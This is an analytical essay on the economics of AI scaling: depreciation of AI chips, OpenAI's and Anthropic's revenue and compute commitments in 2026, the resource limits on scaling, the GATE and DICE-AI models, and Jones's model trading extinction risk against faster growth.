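A buyer also has to judge how long the equipment will earn money. Large technology companies typically spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years in their accounts, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Longer estimated lifetimes for servers and network equipment added $2.6 billion to Meta's 2025 profit of $60.5 billion. Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years, while Amazon cut its estimate from six years to five, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*.

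The investor Michael Burry argues that these lifetimes are too long for chips whose makers release new models every two or three years. He estimates that the largest companies will understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip can last as long as its owner claims and still be a bad investment.

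The timing of a chip's earnings matters as much as its lifespan. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, so the same computing power costs about a third less each year. If an existing chip's earnings fall equally fast, a chip that costs 100 has to earn 45.5 in its first year to pay for itself over five years at a discount rate of 8.5 percent, compared with 25.4 if its earnings stayed level. If customers then arrive a year late, as in Amodei's one-year error, the owner loses 42 percent of the purchase price, compared with 23 percent if earnings stayed level.

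In 2026, however, old chips became more expensive to rent. Between January and October, the rent on Nvidia's H100 rose 35 percent, and the rent on even the six-year-old A100 increased. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* took these figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ornn Data, which sells data on chip prices, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) that old chips will stay useful because they can run models that anyone can download, some of which complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

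The higher rents are good evidence that old chips still work and that customers want them, but weaker evidence about the next five years, because they also reflect a shortage. Rajgopal warns that prices in the small market for used AI chips swing with shortages and gluts. A company can't rely on selling its chips if demand for AI weakens, because other companies would probably be selling too.

Models lose their commercial value much faster than chips do. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and the compute to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to recover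 this spending, but it was the main model for only four, and by then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it. The calculation charges all the research to GPT-5, although some of it probably helped later models.

Over such short periods, the date of a rival's next release matters far more than the discount rate. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to about 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi attributes partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5.

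A short commercial life doesn't rule out profit if sales are large enough. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers. The remaining $13.9 billion was more than twice what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use, which Tom's Hardware put at $5.9 billion or somewhat more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that, after salaries, marketing and other costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, though its second quarter was profitable.

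A five-year chip lease would last about as long as fifteen successive models with GPT-5's lifetime. A company that signs such a lease is betting that it can keep producing models people will pay for.

### Revenue and commitments in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, but its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Jin contrasts these results with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion and operating loss of $567 million. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains.

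| $bn | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 10 | 17 |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | 10.9 | 0.6 |
| Company's revenue forecast | 350 in 2030 | 190–200 in 2028 |
| Future compute | 856 planned for 2026–2030 | about 900 under contract, half of it due through 2030 |

OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a July presentation raised this to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI could still reduce much of this planned spending. Its signed contracts include one with Amazon for $138 billion over eight years (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI上调2030年算力支出预测至7500亿美元 仍称算力不足*) and one with Oracle for $300 billion over five years (Futurism, *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter Will Make You Choke*). Spread evenly, these two contracts cost about $77 billion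 a year, almost twice OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. Payments will start lower because most of the Oracle capacity is still under development.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the forecasts needed to apply Amodei's test to OpenAI. From 2026 to 2030, OpenAI expects revenue of $840 billion, compute spending of $856 billion and other spending of $262 billion. It would therefore need $278 billion from investors or its reserves. Its yearly revenue would have to grow from $36 billion to $350 billion, or by about 77 percent a year.

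Suppose growth comes one year late, so that 2027 repeats 2026's revenue and each later year brings the revenue expected for the year before. OpenAI would lose the $350 billion year and gain a second $36 billion year, which would reduce its total revenue by $314 billion. If it didn't cut spending, its cash needs would more than double, to $592 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and even by its own forecast, that money will run out in 2028. It would have to cancel plans or persuade investors to provide hundreds of billions of dollars more, though it would not necessarily go bankrupt.

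Anthropic has more cash than it had a year ago, but it has also signed much larger contracts. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Its long-term purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in November, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported in September that about 80 percent of an earlier total of $518 billion could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use.

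Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, the contracts alone would exceed it by $35 billion a year. The June reserves would cover this gap for almost four years, but salaries and other costs would shorten that time.

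Under one of these contracts, Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion a month. From early 2027, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Cancelling would reduce Anthropic's average bill to about $66 billion a year, slightly less than its current revenue, but would leave it with less compute for research and for winning back customers.

### The case for buying more

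Anthropic's experience in 2026 also shows that buying compute cautiously can reduce a company's earnings. It told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, and it bought extra capacity at short notice, which usually costs more. OpenAI had larger spending plans but also said in September that it was very short of compute. A company that could have served this demand would have earned more and might have kept customers who went to a rival.

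High profit margins strengthen the case for buying more compute. In the worked example, buying for high demand was worthwhile only if that demand was at least 67 percent likely, because each unit of compute earned only 1.5. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026. If an extra dollar of compute earned as much, it would be worth buying with only a 15 percent chance of finding a customer, or about 18 percent after partner fees and marketing. But the $6.80 figure is an average from a period of shortage. Extra capacity would probably go to customers who pay less, and rivals adding capacity at the same time would push prices down.

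Unsold compute can also go to research. In Amodei's simplified model, a company buys $100 billion of compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If the company has overestimated demand and customers want only half as much, they use $25 billion of the compute and pay $75 billion. The company then loses $25 billion but has $75 billion of compute for research instead of $50 billion. In this model, a company that underestimates demand makes large profits but runs short of compute for research.

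Over-buying is less wasteful if research can use the spare capacity, but research doesn't bring in revenue to cover this year's costs. It also has diminishing returns. Amodei noted that raising research's share of computing from 50 to 70 percent would allow a model only about 1.4 times as large, and that the same money might be better spent on serving customers or on better engineers.

Patel's stronger argument started from human wages, which total about $50 trillion a year. If a data centre will soon hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses, he said, its owner could use them to start companies, discover drugs and improve AI itself, even if existing companies were slow to buy. Trillions of dollars of compute would then be cheap, and a rival that bought it would have a large advantage. Amodei answered that the industry as a whole might spend trillions a year by 2028 or 2029, but a single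 company could still go bankrupt if the breakthrough came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

Both arguments are sound, and the right choice depends heavily on the buyer's reserves. In the worked example, a company with reserves of 20 can buy 66.7 with no risk of ruin in the coming year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned capital spending of up to $200 billion, $185 billion and $135 billion for 2026, and they have profits from other businesses to cover a bad year. A company that depends on AI revenue should buy less than these companies would, even with the same forecast. It can buy more safely if it raises money early or pays extra for contracts it can cancel.

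The year's results favour the buyers, since Anthropic's annualised revenue grew almost sevenfold between January and the third quarter. But a good year doesn't prove that the risk was small, because even the company that buys 66.7 in the example succeeds three times out of four. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) also reports that many large businesses still use AI only for basic tasks that older models can handle. Software developers are already buying, but the contracts for 2028 and later depend on customers who are adopting AI much more slowly.

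Large purchases also affect how fast AI advances. If demand falls short, a company may use compute meant for customers to train stronger models, so over-buying can speed up development. A company that owes $100 billion a year whether or not it uses the compute loses almost $2 billion for each week the compute sits idle. During a pause in training, it can avoid most of that loss if customers are waiting for the capacity.

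## Which resources limit scaling

Even a company with unlimited credit needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and training data. Scarcity of a resource is a reason to hold back only if using less now leaves more for the future. Some resources run down with use. Burning gas in a power station this year leaves less gas for next year, and less room in the atmosphere for carbon dioxide. Other resources, such as a chip's computing time, renew every day, so leaving a chip idle today saves nothing for later.

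### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling asked how quickly a mine owner should sell the contents of a mine. Suppose a tonne of ore sells for p and costs c to extract. The difference, p − c, is the ore's scarcity value. An owner who sells a tonne today and invests the gain at an interest rate r will have (p(0) − c) × e^(rt) after t years. An owner who leaves it in the ground and sells it then will have p(t) − c. If selling now pays better, owners rush to sell and today's price falls. If waiting pays better, they hold back and today's price rises. The market settles where the two are equal:

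p(t) − c = (p(0) − c) × e^(rt)

The scarcity value therefore rises at the interest rate. If ore sells for 30 and costs 20 to extract, then at 5 percent interest its scarcity value of 10 grows to about 16 in ten years and about 27 in twenty.

The rule also determines how fast the stock runs down. If extraction is free and each 1 percent rise in price cuts demand by 1 percent, owners sell a fraction r of the remaining stock each year, much like the person with a fixed stock and logarithmic welfare. Half the stock is gone after 23 years when r is 3 percent, and after 8 years when r is 8.5 percent. A substitute limits the scarcity value even before anyone uses it. If a substitute costing 100 will replace the ore in twenty years, the scarcity value will be 80 then, so it can be only 29 today.

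This argument doesn't apply to chips, because it requires an owner who can choose between selling now and selling later, and unused chip-hours can't be saved for later sale. The price of a chip-hour depends on that day's demand and the number of chips, and over several years on the cost of building more. Rental prices rose during the shortage of 2026, and a glut could bring them down again.

| Resource | Does using less now leave more for later? | What sets its value |
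|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Yes | Hotelling's rule, up to the cost of a substitute |
| Room for emissions under a temperature limit | Yes | Hotelling's rule, up to the cost of clean technology |
| Unused human text | No, because text survives being used | How much it improves the next model |
| Chip-hours, power capacity, staff time | No | Current demand and the cost of adding capacity |

### Human text

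Developers can run out of text they haven't trained on, but training on a book doesn't destroy it. The next model can learn from the same book, so a lab gains nothing by leaving text out of this year's model to save it. The stock of text limits how much fresh text a single training run can use, which matters because larger models need more.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), after adjusting for quality and repeated use. It expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

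A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model), and training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. As a rough estimate, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would then have 15 trillion parameters and take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train, almost 80 times as much as Grok 3. If the compute used in the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from Grok 3's release in early 2025, it would reach that amount in late 2027.

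Not all training runs have grown that fast. Some Claude models of 2026 advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By the same rule of thumb, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the stock. If compute grew fivefold each year from there, training would reach the limit in mid-2030. On this calculation, better methods have therefore delayed the limit for Anthropic by two or three years. Labs can lose part of that gain by training smaller models on more text, which makes the models cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, they would reach the limit in mid-2029.

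Synthetic data, training material that models produce, has helped most where a computer can check the answers. A model can attempt a programming task thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass. OpenAI's models became far more capable between 2023 and late 2025 while their ability to predict text hardly changed, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, credits nearly all of that progress to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Labs can therefore make progress without much more text. It is harder to say how many years synthetic data can delay the limit on training data, especially for subjects where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

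### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's models have kept getting better at predicting the next token, which suggests that text is not yet running short. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

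In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain dated the break in these scores to February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. They describe the loss as

L = E + A / C^α

where C is compute, E is the part that no model can predict, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. If E is 0.6, the loss is 0.9 and the fraction is a tenth, the next three tenfold increases cut the loss by 0.030, 0.027 and 0.024. Steady growth in compute therefore gives a curve that flattens.

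For the loss to fall seven times as fast under this law, the logarithm of effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) must grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had tripled every year before 2026, it would now have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had grown by only 50% a year, it would now have to grow about 17-fold a year. The acceleration is more plausible if growth was unusually slow before 2026. gw argues that it was, citing the widespread view that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then had spare compute to catch up. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

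There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the scores may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts it. General capability indices show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output.

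The OpenAI data are still evidence against the idea that pretraining has plateaued. Raschka (2026) interprets them this way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also kept falling. The OpenAI data are weaker evidence about the supply of prose, because OpenAI tested its models on code. Nobody knows the irreducible loss, E, so we can't tell how much avoidable loss is left.

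### Electricity and chips

Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so electricity limits how fast compute can grow even where fuel is plentiful. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That is an average of about 108 gigawatts, roughly the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors. That year Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest single training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. These are forecasts of how much capacity will be needed by 2030, so they don't show when growth must stop. A developer that can't get 16 gigawatts at one site can spread a run over several.

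Chips limit scaling in much the same way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more, perhaps half of the total for three months. The run was possible, but it would have taken too many chips away from serving customers and running experiments.

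Another calculation by You gives the rate at which capacity must grow to keep up with past practice. Releasing a model with 100 times the compute every two years takes a tenfold increase in capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years takes about a fivefold increase each year, which You thinks might be feasible. New hardware also arrives gradually. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects that most units of an Nvidia system announced for 2027 will not be installed until 2029.

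Better algorithms let a lab do more with each chip, but they don't necessarily make chips less scarce. If an hour of computing produces twice as much useful work, customers will pay more for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that compute prices may be rising for this reason, as one would expect if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows.

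Progress can also speed up without faster growth in chips. *KI macht sich selber besser* (stol.it) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the near-doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

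### Skilled staff

Researchers' time and chip time both renew daily, and each can partly replace the other. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives a rough exchange rate between them. Since May 2024, contestants have made the training 33 times as fast on the same hardware. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. A 33-fold gain is about 350 compounded gains of 1 percent, so the whole improvement took roughly $900,000 of labour. METR calls its estimate very uncertain.

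Many algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale, so a lab needs large amounts of compute to discover them and to benefit from them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves about 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Davidson thinks this is only a small obstacle to rapid progress, guessing that companies measure their progress every few months at the scale they have at the time.

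AI is making staff numbers less of a limit on scaling. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest a shortage of researchers may soon matter less than a shortage of chips.

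### GATE and the planner's budget

How much of its income should a society spend on relieving these limits? Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model, a type of model from climate economics that joins a description of a technical system to a description of the economy. It has three parts:

- The AI development module turns spending on chips, factories and research into effective compute.
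- The automation module turns effective compute into work. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running models supplies more digital workers for each task.
- The macroeconomic module combines this work with human labour and capital to produce output, part of which pays for more AI.

A social planner chooses saving and investment to maximise the present value of consumption. Building faster costs more per unit, and limits on energy and waste heat can slow growth.

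A planner of this type needs a discount rate and a separate planning horizon, which have different effects. Suppose an investment made now will produce 1 unit a year, starting in year 11. The table shows the most a planner should pay for it. Its figures illustrate the principle and are not output from GATE.

| Planning horizon | At 3% | At 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 0 |
| 20 years | 6.3 | 2.9 |
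| 50 years | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 24.8 | 5.2 |

The investment is worthless at any discount rate if the horizon is ten years. Extending the horizon beyond fifty years adds a great deal of value for a planner who discounts at 3 percent but hardly any for one who discounts at 8.5 percent. A finite horizon also distorts the end of the plan, because a planner who ignores everything after year 50 has no reason to invest in year 49. Modellers therefore have to set the horizon well beyond the years they want to study.

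The answer changes again if the same automation would happen anyway and the investment only brings it forward by a year. The planner then gains only the benefit of year 11, worth 0.72 at a 3 percent discount rate, compared with 24.8 for an investment that creates the whole stream of benefits. Anyone who justifies an AI budget by the total value of automation assumes that automation would never happen without that spending.

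Planners in such models tend to invest far more than companies do. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, solved a similar problem in the DICE-AI climate model. Their results imply an optimal AI budget of about $4 trillion in 2030 even if AI does no more for growth than earlier information technology, and around $20 trillion or more if it works like another industrial revolution. These budgets come from dividing the paper's figures for optimal spending on emissions cuts by its ratio of that spending to AI investment. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend at most $520 billion in 2026, including spending unrelated to AI.

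Part of the gap arises because companies collect only some of the benefits of their research. GATE has an optional setting for this, which Epoch AI calls a "myopic" planner. The name is misleading, because this planner looks as far ahead as the standard one but undervalues the benefits of research to everyone else. The rest of the gap is a weaker reason to spend more, because GATE's standard planner knows the future exactly and cannot go bankrupt. In a second optional setting, investors are uncertain how much compute automation needs and learn from results. Epoch AI expects this setting to produce more moderate investment.

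GATE also leaves out much that matters for scaling. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model ignores the quantity and quality of data and represents all improvements in methods with a single number, even though some help only large runs. The list of human tasks never changes, so no new jobs appear as old ones disappear. Technology other than AI produces no growth, and the two labour scenarios are extremes: displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again. More fundamentally, the planner values only consumption, and the model doesn't count an AI catastrophe as a cost, so a large optimal budget in GATE can't show that faster development would be wise.

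### AI and the room for emissions

Ye and colleagues built DICE-AI to compare AI's economic benefits with its effects on the climate. They added an AI sector to Nordhaus's climate model, DICE. In the model, AI raises productivity and automates work, which increases output and therefore emissions. AI equipment also emits more carbon per dollar of capital than other equipment does. But AI helps other industries cut emissions and helps people adapt to warming.

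In the model's modest AI scenario, growth in output per person settles at about 2.1 percent a year. In the fast scenario, it reaches 4.1 percent by 2100, compared with 1.8 percent in the model without AI. If climate policy stays as weak as it is now, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the modest scenario and 0.8°C in the fast one. For AI to add no net emissions, its use in other industries would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28 percent in the modest scenario and 90 percent in the fast one.

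Ye and colleagues took their main discount rate from a survey of economists and tested three others: the average recommendation of philosophers, Stern's rate, and the rate in an earlier version of Nordhaus's model. They expressed gains as the permanent percentage rise in consumption that would be equally good. The losses in the table are shares of AI's total benefit under weak climate policy.

| Source of the rate | Gain, modest AI | Share lost | Gain, fast AI | Share lost |
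|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7.1% | 21% | 86% | 27% |
| Philosophers | 8.1% | 22% | 93% | 27% |
| Stern | 46.9% | 32% | 918% | 45% |
| Nordhaus | 3.7% | 17% | 49% | 18% |

Philosophers' and economists' discount rates give almost the same results. Stern's lower rate makes AI look far better because so much of AI's benefit comes late, but the lower rate increases the climate losses even more. It also roughly doubles the best carbon price. With modest AI, the best price in 2050 is $225 a tonne at Stern's rate, $105 at the economists' rate and $80 at Nordhaus's.

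In this model, a different estimate of climate damage can make AI harmful overall, but no choice of discount rate does. Under the most severe of the three damage estimates, modest AI with weak climate policy loses 106 percent of its benefit, so the world would be better off without it. The best carbon price reduces that loss to 8 percent, and under the main damage estimate it keeps the loss below 5 percent at all four discount rates.

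The results with a 2°C limit come close to Hotelling's rule, because the limit makes the room for emissions something like a fixed stock. From 2025 to 2050, the carbon price rises by about 3.4 percent a year with modest AI and 5.7 percent with fast AI. It rises faster with fast AI because faster growth raises the discount rate under the Ramsey rule. Between 2050 and 2100, however, the price with fast AI falls from $677 to $481, because clean technology has become a substitute for the room for emissions.

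Stricter climate policy also increases the best amount of AI investment. In 2100, the 2°C limit raises it from 3.3 to 3.7 percent of output with modest AI, and from 5.1 to 12.7 percent with fast AI, because less warming raises the returns on AI equipment. The model is highly simplified. It has no separate energy industry, and it leaves out who gets the income and the risk of losing control of AI. Growth in its fast case is also far below the 30 percent that some people expect.

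### Whether scarcity is a reason to slow down

Emissions are the best candidate for such a reason, since emitting today leaves less room to emit later. But on most of Ye and colleagues' estimates, charging AI companies for their emissions would add little to the cost of compute. A gigawatt data centre that runs all year on gas emits about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At $171 a tonne, their highest 2025 price for meeting a 2°C limit, that would cost $600 million. Leasing Anthropic's gigawatt of Google chips costs roughly $8 billion a year, judging by the debt behind it, so the charge would add about 7 percent. At $599 a tonne, the best 2025 price with modest AI and the most severe damage estimate, it would add about 26 percent. A carbon price would encourage companies to use cleaner power much more than to train fewer models.

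The supply of text is no reason to delay scaling, because a lab can't save text by leaving it unused. Chips, power stations and researchers are a weak reason to go ahead, since idle capacity is lost for good. They are also a reason not to build too quickly, because rushing can raise costs. If a rushed power plant costs 30 percent more than one that opens a year later, the buyer should pay the extra only if the additional year of use is worth at least that much. A company can use its ordinary cost of capital to make that comparison.

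Scarcity is therefore not a reason to scale more slowly or more quickly in general. It limits how fast AI can advance, and it raises prices, so companies already take most of those limits into account. A lab that holds back to save resources will mostly leave them to its rivals. The case for deliberately slowing down has to be based on dangers that the prices of chips and electricity don't reflect.

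## How much danger to accept for faster growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs such dangers against faster growth by measuring both in a common unit, welfare. In the simplest version of the model, a social planner chooses how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries the same small chance of extinction each year it runs.

### The stopping rule

Let g be the growth rate while the AI runs, h the yearly hazard, and c consumption per person, with today's level set to 1. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c) to each person in every later year. It also adds a chance h of losing everything, which costs h × u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal:

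u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. This value rises as people get richer, so the planner stops running the AI once life has become too valuable to risk.

With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c and c × u′(c) = 1. After T years of AI, ln c = gT, so the condition becomes 6 + gT = g/h, or

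T = 1/h − 6/g

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner runs AI for T = 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one third. With a 2 percent hazard, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so the planner never starts. Jones chose both hazards only as illustrations, yet the small difference between them determines whether the planner uses AI for 40 years or not at all.

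The case for running AI for the full 40 years is also weaker than it looks. Expected welfare, the chance of survival multiplied by u(c), is 6 without AI and 6.70 after 40 years of it. Stopping after 20 years raises expected welfare to 6.55, which achieves 78 percent of the gain with an 18 percent risk of extinction instead of 33 percent.

### When extra consumption soon loses its value

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but utility does have one when η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. If η is 2 and a year of life is still worth 6 years of consumption today, then u(c) = 7 − 1/c, with c = 1 today. Life today already provides 6 of a possible 7 units of utility, so growth can add at most one more.

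The table applies Jones's rule with a hazard of 1 percent a year. Jones worked out the cases with 10 percent growth and an η of 1, 2 or 3, and the other cases follow from the same equation.

| η | Years of AI at 10% growth | Extinction risk | Years of AI at 30% growth | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 80 | 55% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 8% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 5.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 2.6 | 3% |

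Tripling the growth rate doubles the best running time when η is 1 but hardly changes it when η is 2, because in that case the planner soon has little left to gain. With a 2 percent hazard and 10 percent growth, the planner never starts at any of these values of η.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With η at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth, compared with at most 1.7 percent for the average American.

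### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model allows for the possibility that an AI that speeds up growth also cures diseases. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction, p. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest p worth accepting.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
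|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious planner, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth, because longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units. Jones's planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1 percent. A constant benefit of 1 a year is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or 67, and the planner should accept up to a 25 percent risk of extinction for this gain.

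This result assumes that only AI can lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same reduction 20 years later, the longer lives would justify a risk of only about 8 percent.

A deeper objection, which Jones acknowledges, is that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many would consider extinction much worse. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) changes the model so that each extra person adds less to welfare as the population grows. In one version, the acceptable risk fell from about 30 percent to 8 percent, although a milder version gave 36 percent. harsimony also points out that a society that repeatedly accepts such gambles will eventually be ruined. Three gambles, each with a 30 percent risk of extinction, leave a 34 percent chance of survival.

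A defender can answer that the rule recommends repeating the gamble only if each new one would bring another large gain in lifespan. How much it is worth to avoid extinction also depends on whose welfare the planner counts. For people alive now, a 30 percent chance of dying is equally bad whether or not everyone else dies too, apart from what they care about beyond their own lives.

### What discounting changes

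In the first model, pure time preference has no effect on the best stopping time. Both the extra consumption and the loss from extinction last forever, so discounting shrinks them in the same proportion.

In the second model it does matter, because growth without AI would make later generations rich anyway. Let R be pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate. For an AI that brings unlimited consumption but no change in the death rate, the highest acceptable risk is

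p = 1/(1 + 6(η − 1)) × R/(R + 0.02(η − 1))

With η at 2, the first factor is one seventh, the share of possible welfare that people today lack. Even an extremely impatient planner would therefore accept at most a 14 percent risk. The second factor shrinks as R falls, because a patient planner gives more weight to later generations, who would be rich even without AI.

The next table applies the model to people alive now, so it leaves out births. It assumes an η of 2 and unlimited consumption.

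| Pure time preference | Highest risk, same death rate | Highest risk, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3% | 9.5% | 21% |

A more patient planner accepts less danger if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also lengthens lives, because most of the added years come late.

The same reversal is more extreme for an observer who counts future people. If the population is stable and pure time preference is zero, R is zero, and no risk is worth taking for wealth alone. But in one of Jones's examples with very little discounting, halving the death rate justifies a risk of about 91 percent. With the birth rate unchanged, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. If births also fell, keeping the population the same size, longer lives would add nothing to this observer's total. The 91 percent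 figure therefore depends on valuing a larger population, and is not a reason for a government acting for living people to take such a risk.

### Growth without AI, and the chance to wait

The first model becomes more cautious if the economy would keep growing at 2 percent without AI. AI then adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction destroys a future that was improving anyway. With logarithmic utility and pure time preference δ, the planner should stop when

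6 + ln c + 0.02/δ = (g − 0.02)/h

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the best running time falls from 40 years to 15 if δ is 4 percent, to 10 if it is 2 percent, and to zero if it is 1 percent. If η is 2, a planner whose δ is below 7 percent never runs the AI. Because δ discounts welfare, a government should not set it to the 3 percent rate it uses for consumption. That rate already includes the wealth effect in the Ramsey rule, and the utility function would count it again.

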